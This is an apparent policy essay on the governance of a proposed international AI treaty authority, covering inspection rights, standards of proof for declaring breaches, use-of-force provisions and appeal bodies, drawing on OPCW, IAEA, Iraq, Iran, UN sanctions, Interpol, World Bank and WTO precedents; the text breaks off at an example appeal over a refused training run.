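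Part of this result is true almost by definition, since one state's right to inspect is another state's duty to admit inspectors. The coding also recorded whether a mechanism existed but not whom it applied to. On these measures the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild, although it requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons and exempts the five countries it recognises as having them. The MIRI draft would score highly for access, but the score would not show that two countries hold most of that access. The study supports the worry that appeals get neglected as inspections grow stronger, but it provides much less evidence that strong inspections concentrate power.

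Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, used data from the same centre to study who carries out inspections. International bodies were responsible for 21% of the 99 mechanisms in their sample, but for nine of the 13 that involved challenge inspections. They conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. Thirteen cases are too few to confirm this, and some of the procedures may never have been used, like the one for chemical weapons.

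They also found that institutional inspectors tended to have access to wider areas, while inspectors from another state could look more closely at particular items. An AI treaty could divide the work in the same way. American and Chinese teams could examine each other's declared chips, which both would want to do anyway, while the agency's own staff searched for hidden clusters in every country. For the near future, Chennery and colleagues recommend making bilateral agreements that let governments oversee AI laboratories, and preparing for an international inspectorate in the meantime.

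### Reducing the leverage

Barring accused states from voting on their own inspections would not be enough on a council of two, because the decision would fall to the accused state's main rival. The treaty therefore needs either more council members or some inspections that require no vote.

The United States and Russia have accepted inspections that did not need a vote. New START, the nuclear treaty they signed in 2010, allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year. These covered only declared bases, and inspecting a declared base is less sensitive than searching for a secret site. But the MIRI draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any country, so it could reserve ten of them for requests that nobody can veto. A hostile government could waste some of those ten on harassment, but not every week. Regular use would also make the inspections less insulting.

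A wider council could decide on the other ten. It would give smaller countries a say, but also give great powers more votes to buy with aid or trade. A double majority would make this harder. For example, the treaty could divide the council into countries with large AI industries and countries without them, and let inspections go ahead unless majorities in both groups voted to stop them. A great power would then need support from outside its own group to block an inspection. If the rule instead required both groups to approve an inspection, the countries with large AI industries could protect each other by voting no.

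Mixed teams could replace the two national inspectors who approve training runs. Suppose inspectors judge independently and each wrongly refuses 5% of harmless runs. If two inspectors must both agree, developers lose about 10% of these runs (1 − 0.95²). If any two of three inspectors can approve a run, they lose only 0.7%. But the more forgiving rule is easier to cheat. If each inspector spots 80% of dangerous runs, the pair would approve 4% of them and the team of three about 10%. One solution would be to let any single inspector halt a run for a few days by giving a technical reason, and then let the whole team decide.

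Inspectors' nationality may matter less than who employs them. UNSCOM's inspectors came from many countries but still depended on their home governments for pay and promotion. The Technical Body could hire its own inspectors on fixed contracts and follow Blix's policy of accepting intelligence without giving any in return, though governments might then share less. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China will insist on verifying compliance through their own analysis. The treaty could meet that demand by letting each government see the raw evidence from the other's territory, but only the conclusions about other countries.

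Fixed dues for all members would be safer than voluntary gifts, which donors can reserve for inspections they like. But the OPCW's dues are fixed, and the United States still has not paid in full. Limiting each country's share would reduce the damage when a member doesn't pay. If no member could pay more than 15% of the budget, the agency would need at least seven contributors, and losing one would hurt its work but not stop it. The UN financed UNMOVIC from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, so its inspections did not depend on annual payments from members. A small levy on new AI chips could fund an AI authority in a similar way, though the agency would then benefit financially when more chips were sold.

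The main objection to all of these reforms is still that great powers will not join without special rights. The United States and China joined the chemical weapons treaty without a veto over inspections on their own soil. But the law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty undid some of this equality by letting the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A veto written into the treaty might be more honest, since other members would know about it when they joined.

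Special rights also drive countries away from treaties. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and later built nuclear weapons. South Korea or the Netherlands might refuse a treaty that gave two competitors control over its training runs and equipment sales.

The objection is strongest for inspections inside the United States and China, where military secrets are at stake. If neither country would join without some protection for those secrets, the treaty could let each postpone a fixed number of inspections on its own territory every year, as long as it publicly explained each delay and the site's exits and power supply were monitored continuously in the meantime. Both countries have much less security reason to veto an inspection in Brazil, or to delay a Korean training run that the agency's own inspectors have approved.

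## What proof is needed before a state is declared in breach?

After inspectors visit a site, someone has to decide whether their findings amount to a breach. Suppose sensors at a declared data centre in Norway record a power pattern that looks like training, although the operator has permission only to run existing models. The operator may be cheating, or it may be stress-testing newly installed chips at full power.

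An AI authority could take six steps from this alarm to a punishment. Software or a duty analyst notices the signal. The secretariat asks the Norwegian government for an explanation, in confidence. If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors visit. They then make a technical finding on what happened and how sure they are. The governing council makes the political decision on whether those facts break the treaty. Finally, the council may impose a penalty itself or request one from the UN Security Council.

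Different people should make these decisions. An analyst who raised an alarm wants to be proved right, so a colleague should assess Norway's explanation. Inspectors are the best judges of whether a training run took place, but nobody has chosen them to decide whether Norway should face sanctions. Governments have that authority, but they should not be able to change the inspectors' findings to justify the sanctions they prefer.

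### What an alarm is worth

Imagine that the authority monitors 1,000 sites and 10 of them are cheating. Its test catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sites. On average it will flag 9.5 cheats and 49.5 honest sites, so the share of flags that are true is

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%.

About five out of six flagged sites are innocent, because there are 99 honest sites for every one that is cheating. If only one site in 1,000 were cheating, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

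A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. For example, after a power sensor raises an alarm, inspectors could re-run random parts of the operator's declared work. If this test is equally accurate and the authority acts only when both tests indicate a breach, 78% of the sites it acts against will be guilty.

| Tests a site must fail | Cheats flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flags that are true |
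|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Two, independent | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Three, independent | 8.6 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Two, where half of the first test's false alarms also fool the second | 9.0 | 26.0 | 26% |

A stress test that sets off a false alarm on a chip sensor will probably set one off on the building's electricity meter too, so the two alarms amount to one piece of evidence. Requiring more alarms before declaring a breach also lets more cheats escape. The authority misses one cheat in 20 if it requires an alarm from one detector, and about one in seven if it requires alarms from three separate detectors.

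A credible tip raises the probability that a site is cheating before any test is run. If one in five sites that informants report is cheating, a single positive test makes guilt about 83% likely. But a hostile government can invent tips, so the authority would need to record how often each source has been right.

Nuclear inspectors have worked with numbers like these for decades. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical goals in 1977 for the probability of detecting a diversion of nuclear material and the probability of raising a false alarm. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. An AI authority could publish its own error rates so that council members would know how little a single flag proves. It could not calculate exactly what share of its flags were correct, since nobody knows how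 many sites are in violation.

### Reasonable grounds

In 2018 the OPCW's members told its secretariat to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators name a perpetrator only if they have "reasonable grounds". In the investigators' first report, the OPCW (2020) defines this as enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. It compares the test to the one the International Criminal Court applies before issuing an arrest warrant, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that the court needs to convict.

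The standard is therefore high enough to support an accusation, but not a conviction. The team has no authority to rule that Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, and leaves that decision to the member states. The secretariat needs much less evidence to raise a concern, because the convention requires it to tell the council about any "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" over compliance.

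The investigators have been more cautious than their standard requires. Their first report concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. They described this as the only conclusion they could reasonably reach from all the evidence. They also thought such attacks must have been ordered at the highest levels of the armed forces, but did not name anyone in the chain of command because the evidence on that point was too weak.

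This kind of work is slow. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) attributed an October 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita, which injured 35 named people, to a Syrian air force helicopter. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and consulted outside experts who had not worked on the incident before. It examined whether the scene had been staged. It also considered the Assad government's account, but found no concrete information to support it.

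Nine years would be far too long for an AI authority trying to stop a training run, but much of the delay had little to do with the standard of proof. The team did not start work until 2019, and Syria kept it out of the country until after the Assad government fell in December 2024. An AI authority with staff and sensors already at the site could meet the same standard much sooner.

The OPCW's members acted on a modest standard of proof and imposed a modest penalty. After the first report, the council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the members suspended some of its privileges, including its vote. According to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), attempts at tougher enforcement failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. Evidence that would justify an arrest is a defensible basis for suspending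 a state's vote, because the members can restore the vote later.

### When the accused has to explain

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Iraq had to show that it no longer had banned weapons. Inspectors returned that month after four years away. By 14 February 2003 they had found no weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq had still not accounted for many banned weapons, according to the United Nations' *Iraq Cooperating with Disarmament Procedures, but Many Banned Weapons Remain Unaccounted For* (2003). American-led investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, but Iraq had not kept records that could prove this.

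A register of AI chips would produce the same problem. If an operator with 100,000 chips cannot account for one in a thousand, 100 chips are missing, six times as many as the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. They may be in a secret cluster, or somebody may have thrown them away when they broke. Missing records are a good reason to investigate, but they do not show that a secret cluster exists.

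On 7 March 2003 Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that verification would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", according to the United Nations. The United States believed Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but ElBaradei said his inspectors had found no evidence of any intended use except making rockets, according to PBS (2003). France, Russia, China and Germany wanted the inspections to continue. Other governments argued that Iraq was cooperating only because armies were gathering on its borders, and might stop once the armies left.

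The Security Council never voted to end the inspections. UN staff left Iraq on 18 March, after Britain and the United States warned that the staff might not be safe. Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that he presented a plan for the remaining disarmament work on 19 March, the day the war began. The United States and its allies applied their own standard of proof instead of the inspectors'.

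The Americans did have some reason to distrust a clean report. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq regularly without discovering its secret nuclear weapons programme. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues trace the IAEA's later reforms to that failure. Within about twelve years, Iraq had been the subject of both mistakes that a standard of proof is meant to balance, a missed breach and a false accusation.

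The IAEA's 2025 finding against Iran was also based on missing explanations. Since 2019 its inspectors had been asking about man-made uranium particles found at places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. They concluded that three of these places had belonged to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. They could not tell whether Iran had used up the nuclear material from these sites, mixed it with declared material or hidden it. Iran insisted that it had declared everything. The board called for cooperation in five resolutions before it found Iran in breach.

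In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's board gave two main reasons for finding Iran in breach. It found that Iran's failure to cooperate was itself a breach, and that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The second test is met when inspectors cannot rule out diversion, even if there is no proof that it occurred. Without a test like this, a state could avoid any finding by refusing inspectors access.

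People can easily mistake such a finding for proof of a weapons programme. Israel's foreign ministry said the resolution confirmed a "systematic clandestine nuclear weapons programme", according to Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA’s credibility*. But the programme described in the resolution had ended two decades earlier, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told an interviewer that his agency could not say Iran was systematically trying to build a weapon (LaPresse (2025)). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* said the evidence of safeguards violations was clear and compelling, but mostly added detail to what was already known. An AI authority should therefore publish, with each finding, a list of what the evidence does not establish.

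### Did the finding cause the strikes?

Israel had started planning its attack on Iran long before the finding, though it struck less than a day after the vote. Ynetnews' *Netanyahu* quotes Israel's prime minister as saying that he had ordered the operation in November 2024 and first planned it for late April. The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* cites two people who said that senior Israeli officials had decided by March to strike by June at the latest. One of the two explained that Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by later in the year. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Project?* (2025) reports that the government formally decided to attack on 9 June, three days before the vote, after talks between the United States and Iran appeared to have failed.

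Netanyahu had reasons to present the attack as long planned, but the other two accounts agree with him, so the finding did not cause the decision to attack. Israel may have expected the vote and may have hoped that a formal finding of breach would soften criticism, though it did not cite the resolution as its justification.

The politics of the vote made the finding easier for Iran to dismiss. Two days beforehand, the United States had urged eight board members to support the resolution or not to vote, according to Egypt Independent. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The lobbying doesn't make the inspectors' samples less reliable, but it shows why the facts should be published separately from the vote, so that nobody can reject them just by pointing to how governments voted.

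The official process was much slower than the military action. In June 2025 the board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and expressed support for diplomacy. Fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, it voted 23 to 3 to make the report. Sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

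In the meantime the IAEA had lost track of the material that worried it most, Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes, and inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's safeguards glossary uses 25 kg as the amount from which a state might make one bomb, so this would be enough for about ten. An attack on a data centre could also cause inspectors to lose track of an AI model. It might destroy the logs that would show what the chips had been doing, while any copies of the model survived elsewhere.

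### Five days to answer

The MIRI draft would give an accused state far less time than Iran had. Under Article XI, any party with a concern about another notifies that state, the Director-General and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues suggest that even five days may be too long.

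If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask the council to step in. The council may have the Technical Body collect documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it decides there was a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The draft does not set a standard of proof for any of these measures. It gives the accused state no right to see the evidence and does not specify what happens if the state fails to reply.

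Whether five days is too long depends on the number of chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds,

or just under three days, so the run could finish before the explanation was due. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 29 days, and one of 100 chips would need most of a year. IAEA planners already adjust for this kind of difference. They assume that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium, and they schedule inspections accordingly. An AI treaty could likewise set shorter deadlines for larger clusters.

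Article XII allows any party to use force if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. The listed options include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. The response must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Governments should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, but the draft waives this in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". An accuser could presumably call almost any training run time-sensitive, and Article XI does not require it to wait out the five days.

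The draft also makes it easier to bomb a data centre than to inspect one, because a challenge inspection needs the consent of both council members and a strike needs nobody's. The inspection requires "credible information" and the strike requires "credible evidence". The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but need not publish the evidence.

The council reviews the attack afterwards, considering whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. It can respond with the same measures it uses for other violations, which don't include compensation. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could presumably block a ruling against itself. The other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" protective actions, but a country that had just lost a data centre to a mistaken strike would readily argue that the strike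 wasn't measured.

Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a government from defending itself, and that stating the threat openly will deter cheating. They hope their deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling. They also cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes show that governments attack suspected weapons programmes, but they also weaken the case for such attacks, since inspectors now know less about Iran's uranium than they did before.

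The argument for speed is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, suggests that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours, minutes or seconds, though others may take months. Someone who already has a powerful model could switch off a safety feature without starting a new training run, and a five-day procedure would be too slow to catch that in time.

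But a state can exceed the limit without building superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft's deliberately cautious limit allows. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months. If inspectors found such a run in its first weeks, they would have time for a second test and a hearing. They would have less time if training methods improved, and much less if they discovered the cluster late.

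A state's intentions are harder to verify than its chips. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and points out that the United States and Israel seemed to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, although they agreed on most of the facts. The draft's phrase "imminently intends" would make a decision to use force depend on that kind of disputed judgement. The draft could instead require evidence of an act, such as assembling a hidden cluster or disabling sensors.

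### Matching the proof to the consequence

The right standard of proof depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a state is guilty, *W* the harm done by acting against an innocent state, and *D* the extra harm done by delaying action against a guilty one. The authority should act when

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

A three-day pause at a site with 10,000 H100s would waste about $2 million of computing time at 2025 rental prices. If letting a real violation continue for those three days would be ten times as harmful as pausing an innocent site, a 9% chance of guilt is enough for the authority to order the pause, and a single alarm in the earlier example would justify it. A missile strike requires much stronger evidence. If hitting an innocent site would be ten times as harmful as first trying something milder against a guilty one, the accuser should be at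 least 91% sure.

This suggests a ladder of standards like the following.

| Measure | Who decides | Proof needed | Right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Secretariat | An anomaly that staff cannot explain | The state answers in confidence |
| Pause of up to a week at a declared site | Director-General | One alarm, checked by a second analyst | The pause ends early if inspectors accept the explanation |
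| Loss of votes or closer monitoring | Council | Reasonable grounds, based on at least two independent kinds of evidence | The state sees the evidence and answers before the vote |
| Sanctions or surrender of chips | Council | Clear and convincing evidence, reviewed by inspectors new to the case | A hearing, with the state's reply published |
| Force | UN Security Council | No reasonable doubt about the facts, and no milder way to stop the danger | A hearing, unless the state has refused one |

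The short pause matters most, because it lets the authority act quickly on weak evidence without doing anything irreversible. Once training on the chips has stopped, giving the state five days to explain is not dangerous, and ten might be fairer. The treaty could require new evidence for each extension to prevent a hostile government from renewing pauses indefinitely.

The inspectors should make the technical finding and attach any dissenting views, because suppressing disagreement can do lasting damage, as the OPCW found after the Douma attack. Intelligence that a government refuses to show the accused state could justify an inspection but should not support a penalty. A guilty state would sometimes escape punishment because the only proof was secret, but inspectors could use the intelligence to look for their own evidence.

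A state could also exploit the higher standards by hiding what the inspectors need. The treaty should therefore make refusing access a separate breach, as the IAEA's board did with Iran. To prove it, the inspectors would only have to show that they asked for access and did not get it. Refusal would justify closer monitoring or sanctions and would increase *D*, since milder measures would no longer work. But a state may refuse for reasons other than hiding something. Iran's ambassador told the board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", as reported in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The inspectors would therefore have to offer alternatives, such as cameras or a later visit, before reporting a refusal.

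*D* measures only the extra risk of trying something else before bombing, so it may be small even if superintelligence would kill everyone. Cutting a data centre's power for a week, for example, may stop the run just as well. *W* may be enormous, because a mistaken strike could start a war between nuclear powers. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will object that *D* is practically infinite, so even a 1% suspicion justifies an attack. That would be true if bombing were the only way to stop the run. The objection also has more force when a state has expelled the inspectors and a large run is nearly finished, because waiting is then dangerous and requiring near-certainty could be a fatal mistake.

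Governments may also ignore the standards when they vote. Council members could claim to find the evidence clear and convincing because an ally asked them to. The treaty could reduce this by barring the council from imposing a penalty unless the inspectors certify that the evidence meets the relevant standard. This would make it harder for members to punish an innocent rival, though they could still spare a guilty ally. It would also give the inspectors a great deal of power and governments a stronger motive to pressure them.

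One weakness of requiring Security Council approval is that the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto any use of force against themselves. Few governments would bomb a data centre in one of those countries anyway. Smaller states would be less protected, since a great power could attack them without approval, as the United States did in Iraq. The treaty cannot prevent that, but it can leave out the MIRI draft's promise not to retaliate. An attacker that claimed self-defence would then have to justify itself under the UN Charter, because the treaty would not have given permission in advance.

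## Who can appeal against the agency's decisions?

A state accused of breaking an AI treaty would have diplomats to argue its case, but a company whose training run the inspectors refuse, or a researcher told to drop a topic, would first have to persuade a government to take up the case. The dispute procedure in Miotti's draft, for example, is open only to states. Arms control agreements have the same gap. A hackathon project that coded 128 of them found that rights to challenge a finding lagged behind powers to inspect.

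Elsewhere, the company would sue. But an AI authority would almost certainly have immunity, which can defeat even a very strong claim.

### What immunity meant in Haiti

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, downstream of a UN peacekeeping base with poor sanitation. Soldiers had recently arrived at the base from Nepal, where cholera was circulating. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and made some 800,000 ill. The UN's agreement with Haiti called for a commission to hear claims from people harmed by the peacekeepers, but nobody set one up. About 5,000 victims filed claims directly with the UN in November 2011. Fifteen months later, the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters.

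Victims then sued in New York. The convention that gives the UN its immunity also obliges it to provide another way to settle private claims, and the victims' lawyers argued that the UN could not claim immunity while failing to meet that obligation. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016. The judges held that the UN keeps its immunity whether or not it provides another way to settle claims.

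Ban Ki-moon, then the UN Secretary-General, apologised that December and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims. By 2020 donors had provided about 5% of the money.

A treaty had already promised the Haitian victims a remedy, but there was no body with members, a budget and a duty to take their case. An AI treaty would therefore have to create such a body before the authority makes its first decision.

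European judges have been a little less deferential. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights treated the existence of a reasonable alternative to suing as an important factor in deciding whether to uphold an organisation's immunity. But in 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity against a claim by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had no alternative, so a company could not count on this argument.

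Agencies take the risk of losing their immunity seriously. In their *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025), the heads of the commission that reviews Interpol's files said that an effective remedy ultimately safeguards Interpol's immunity. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) makes the same point about the Bank's complaints bodies. A good appeals procedure would therefore serve an AI authority's own interests by helping to protect its immunity.

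### How Kadi changed a sanctions list

In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaida. Every UN member then had to freeze his money. The committee gave him no hearing and showed him no evidence, and it could remove him only if all fifteen members agreed. Since Kadi could not sue the Security Council, he sued the European Union, which had frozen his European assets under its own regulation.

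Kadi lost in 2005, when a lower EU court decided that it had almost no power to review a measure required by the Security Council. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It held that EU laws must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN resolution, and that the EU had denied him a hearing and effective judicial review. It did not judge the UN listing itself. The court gave the EU three months to fix the violations. The EU sent Kadi a brief summary of the reasons, considered his reply and froze his money again.

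European governments now risked breaking EU law if they followed the UN list and breaking their UN obligations if they didn't. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. Removal still needed the committee's consensus, which another EU court criticised when it struck down the second freeze in September 2010. In June 2011 the Security Council reversed the rule, so that a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing now comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members oppose the removal or one of them refers the matter to the full Council.

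The Council made both reforms soon after European court rulings, and in 2024 people on its other sanctions lists still had no Ombudsperson, which suggests that the courts mattered a great deal. They were not the only cause, since Switzerland and other governments had been campaigning for fairer procedures for years.

The committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him, following a review by the Ombudsperson. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld his successful challenge to the second freeze. It ruled that at least one of the stated reasons needed enough evidence to support it, and that officials could withhold secret evidence from Kadi but not from the judges.

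A researcher could try the same approach under the MIRI draft, which relies on national governments to enforce its research bans. A German researcher who could not sue the authority could still challenge the German law that enforces the bans. If the judges struck the law down, Germany would have to violate either its constitution or the treaty. A credible international appeal would give the judges a reason not to strike down the law. This approach would not help a researcher in a country where judges do what the government wants.

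The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments for four to six months, talks to the petitioner for another two to four months, and then reports to the committee. The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list today. Governments choose whether to share classified evidence, and the petitioner does not see it.

By the end of 2021, the committee had decided 88 cases through this process and granted 65 of the requests (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021). By early 2024, it had decided 100 and granted 70 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024), so only five of the next twelve petitioners succeeded. Twelve cases are too few to show that the process has become stricter, and the success rate may have fallen because the people with the weakest cases against them applied first. A later report put the total at 108 completed cases in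 about fourteen years (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024).

### Interpol's files and the World Bank's projects

Interpol circulates "red notices", which ask police around the world to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person. Some governments have used them to pursue dissidents. Anyone can ask the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files whether Interpol holds data on them, and can ask for that data to be deleted. Interpol must follow the commission's decisions.

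This body handles far more cases than the Ombudsperson. It completed 2,717 requests in 2024, though many applicants only asked what data Interpol held. New admissible requests rose from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF annual activity report for 2024* (2026).

The commission found that the data broke Interpol's rules in about 60% of deletion cases, but this figure makes the commission seem bolder than it is. Some of those cases were easy because the police force that supplied the data never answered the commission's questions. In the harder cases, which the members decided together in session, they found 65% of the data compliant. McHenry and Kamara also stressed that the commission can decide only whether the data comply with Interpol's rules, not whether an applicant is guilty or whether the police have their facts right. A similar limit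 would prevent an AI appeals body from resolving most disputes over refused runs, because they would be about technical facts.

The commission is supposed to answer access requests within four months and deletion requests within nine, but it has a large backlog, and McHenry expected the delays to get worse in 2025. Interpol's own staff contributed to the problem by taking too long to tell the commission whether a file existed. An agency can weaken its reviewers by responding slowly, without interfering in their decisions. Interpol's members voted in 2024 to give the commission more money, and the commission's staff now get prompt replies.

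Until recently, the commission had to keep applicants' information confidential but Interpol's secretariat did not. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (2026) explains that a revision has extended this duty to the secretariat, which matters more now that the commission must forward it every new admissible request. Confidentiality would be essential for an AI company, since an appeal over a training method has to describe the method. Interpol's commission may also dismiss a request that seriously abuses its procedures.

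The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over the dams it had financed on India's Narmada river. Two or more people who believe a Bank project has harmed them, or will, can ask the Panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own policies. The Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) protect its three members from pressure better than the Ombudsperson's rules do. Each member serves a single five-year term and may not work for the World Bank Group afterwards, and former Bank staff must wait two years before joining the Panel.

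The World Bank's Inspection Panel has little power. It needs the approval of the Bank's board before it can investigate, according to the Panel's *Mandate and Procedures*. It reports what it finds but may not recommend a remedy, unlike comparable bodies at other development banks, as the World Bank Group Task Force notes. The Bank's managers write the plan to fix the problems. Around its 25th anniversary, the Panel had received 128 complaints and was on its 36th investigation, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. By May 2026 it had received 186 complaints, according to IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026).

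| | UN Ombudsperson | Interpol's commission | World Bank Inspection Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | People and organisations on the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list | Anybody who thinks Interpol holds data on them | Two or more people affected by a project |
| Who decides | A Security Council committee, on the Ombudsperson's recommendation | The commission | The Panel makes findings and the board decides what to do |
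| Secret evidence | The Ombudsperson sees what governments agree to share | Either side can ask to withhold material from the other | Usually not an issue, but complainants can stay anonymous |
| Is the result binding? | Yes, unless the committee or the Council overrules it | Yes | No |
| Time | Roughly nine months to a year | Four or nine months on paper, often longer | Varies; optional mediation can take 12 to 18 months |
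| Cases | 108 completed by late 2024 | 2,717 completed in 2024 | 186 received by May 2026 |

An AI authority would need an appeals body that makes binding decisions, like Interpol's, and follows the Panel's rules on independence. That body would probably also have a caseload closer to Interpol's, because the MIRI draft requires approval for runs that cost as little as $6,000. None of the three existing bodies is fast enough. Suppose a Korean company has 500 H100s sitting idle while it appeals the refusal of a run. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the idle chips cost it $24,000 to $36,000 a day, or about $6.5 million to $10 million over nine months. The chips are worth about $16 million.

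### Disabling a review body

Until 2019, governments that lost a trade dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) could appeal to its Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three to hear a case. Members served four-year terms, and filling a seat required consensus, so any government could block an appointment.

In 2016 the Obama administration refused Seung Wha Chang of South Korea a second term on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. The Trump and Biden administrations then blocked every new appointment. American officials complained that the judges invented obligations that governments had never accepted, missed their 90-day deadline and went on hearing cases after their terms had ended. Other governments shared some of these complaints. In December 2019 two more terms expired, which left one judge, too few to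 hear new appeals.

A government that loses the first stage of a World Trade Organization case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only the governments that join, and the United States did not join.

If the MIRI council appointed appeal judges by consensus, either Washington or Beijing could block appointments. The treaty could keep judges in office for up to a year until their successors arrive. If a seat stayed empty for 60 days, an outsider such as the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration could fill it from a list that the parties agreed on when they signed. Governments would also need a legitimate way to respond to rulings they think are wrong. They could vote to change the rule for future cases without removing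 the judges or changing the outcome of the decided case.

Governments can also leave a review body in place and ignore it. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman is the watchdog for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private lending arm. In June 2026 the IFC's board rejected the watchdog's finding that the IFC had broken its safeguard policies when it backed aggressive microfinance lenders in Cambodia. The watchdog's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned the day after the board announced its response (Dooley, 2026, *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*).

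That same month, the boards decided to merge the watchdog, the Inspection Panel and a mediation service into one body under a single head. The World Bank (2026) said that the new body would be independent of management and that pending cases would continue. The Bretton Woods Project objected in *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) that the boards had approved the merger before anybody had written the new body's policy. The law professors Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, who helped to establish the Panel, had argued in May that three members can resist pressure better than one head. The merger may still turn out well, but it shows how much a review body depends on the institution it reviews if that institution's board can redesign it. An AI treaty should therefore set out the appeals body's powers in its main text, so that the governing council could not change them alone.

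If a review body is too weak to help people, they may go to court instead. IPS gives the example of a coal-fired power plant in India, where the IFC ignored its watchdog's findings. Villagers sued the IFC in the United States, and in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected its claim to absolute immunity, ruling that it has no more immunity than a foreign government, which can be sued over some commercial activities. Lower courts still dismissed the case because the conduct at issue had mostly taken place in India, but by then the IFC had spent years in litigation.

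### An appeal against a refused training run

Suppose the Korean company wants to train a weather model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take its 500 chips about a month. The inspectors refuse to allow it because one technique is not on the approved list. The company says the technique is a trivial variation on an approved one.

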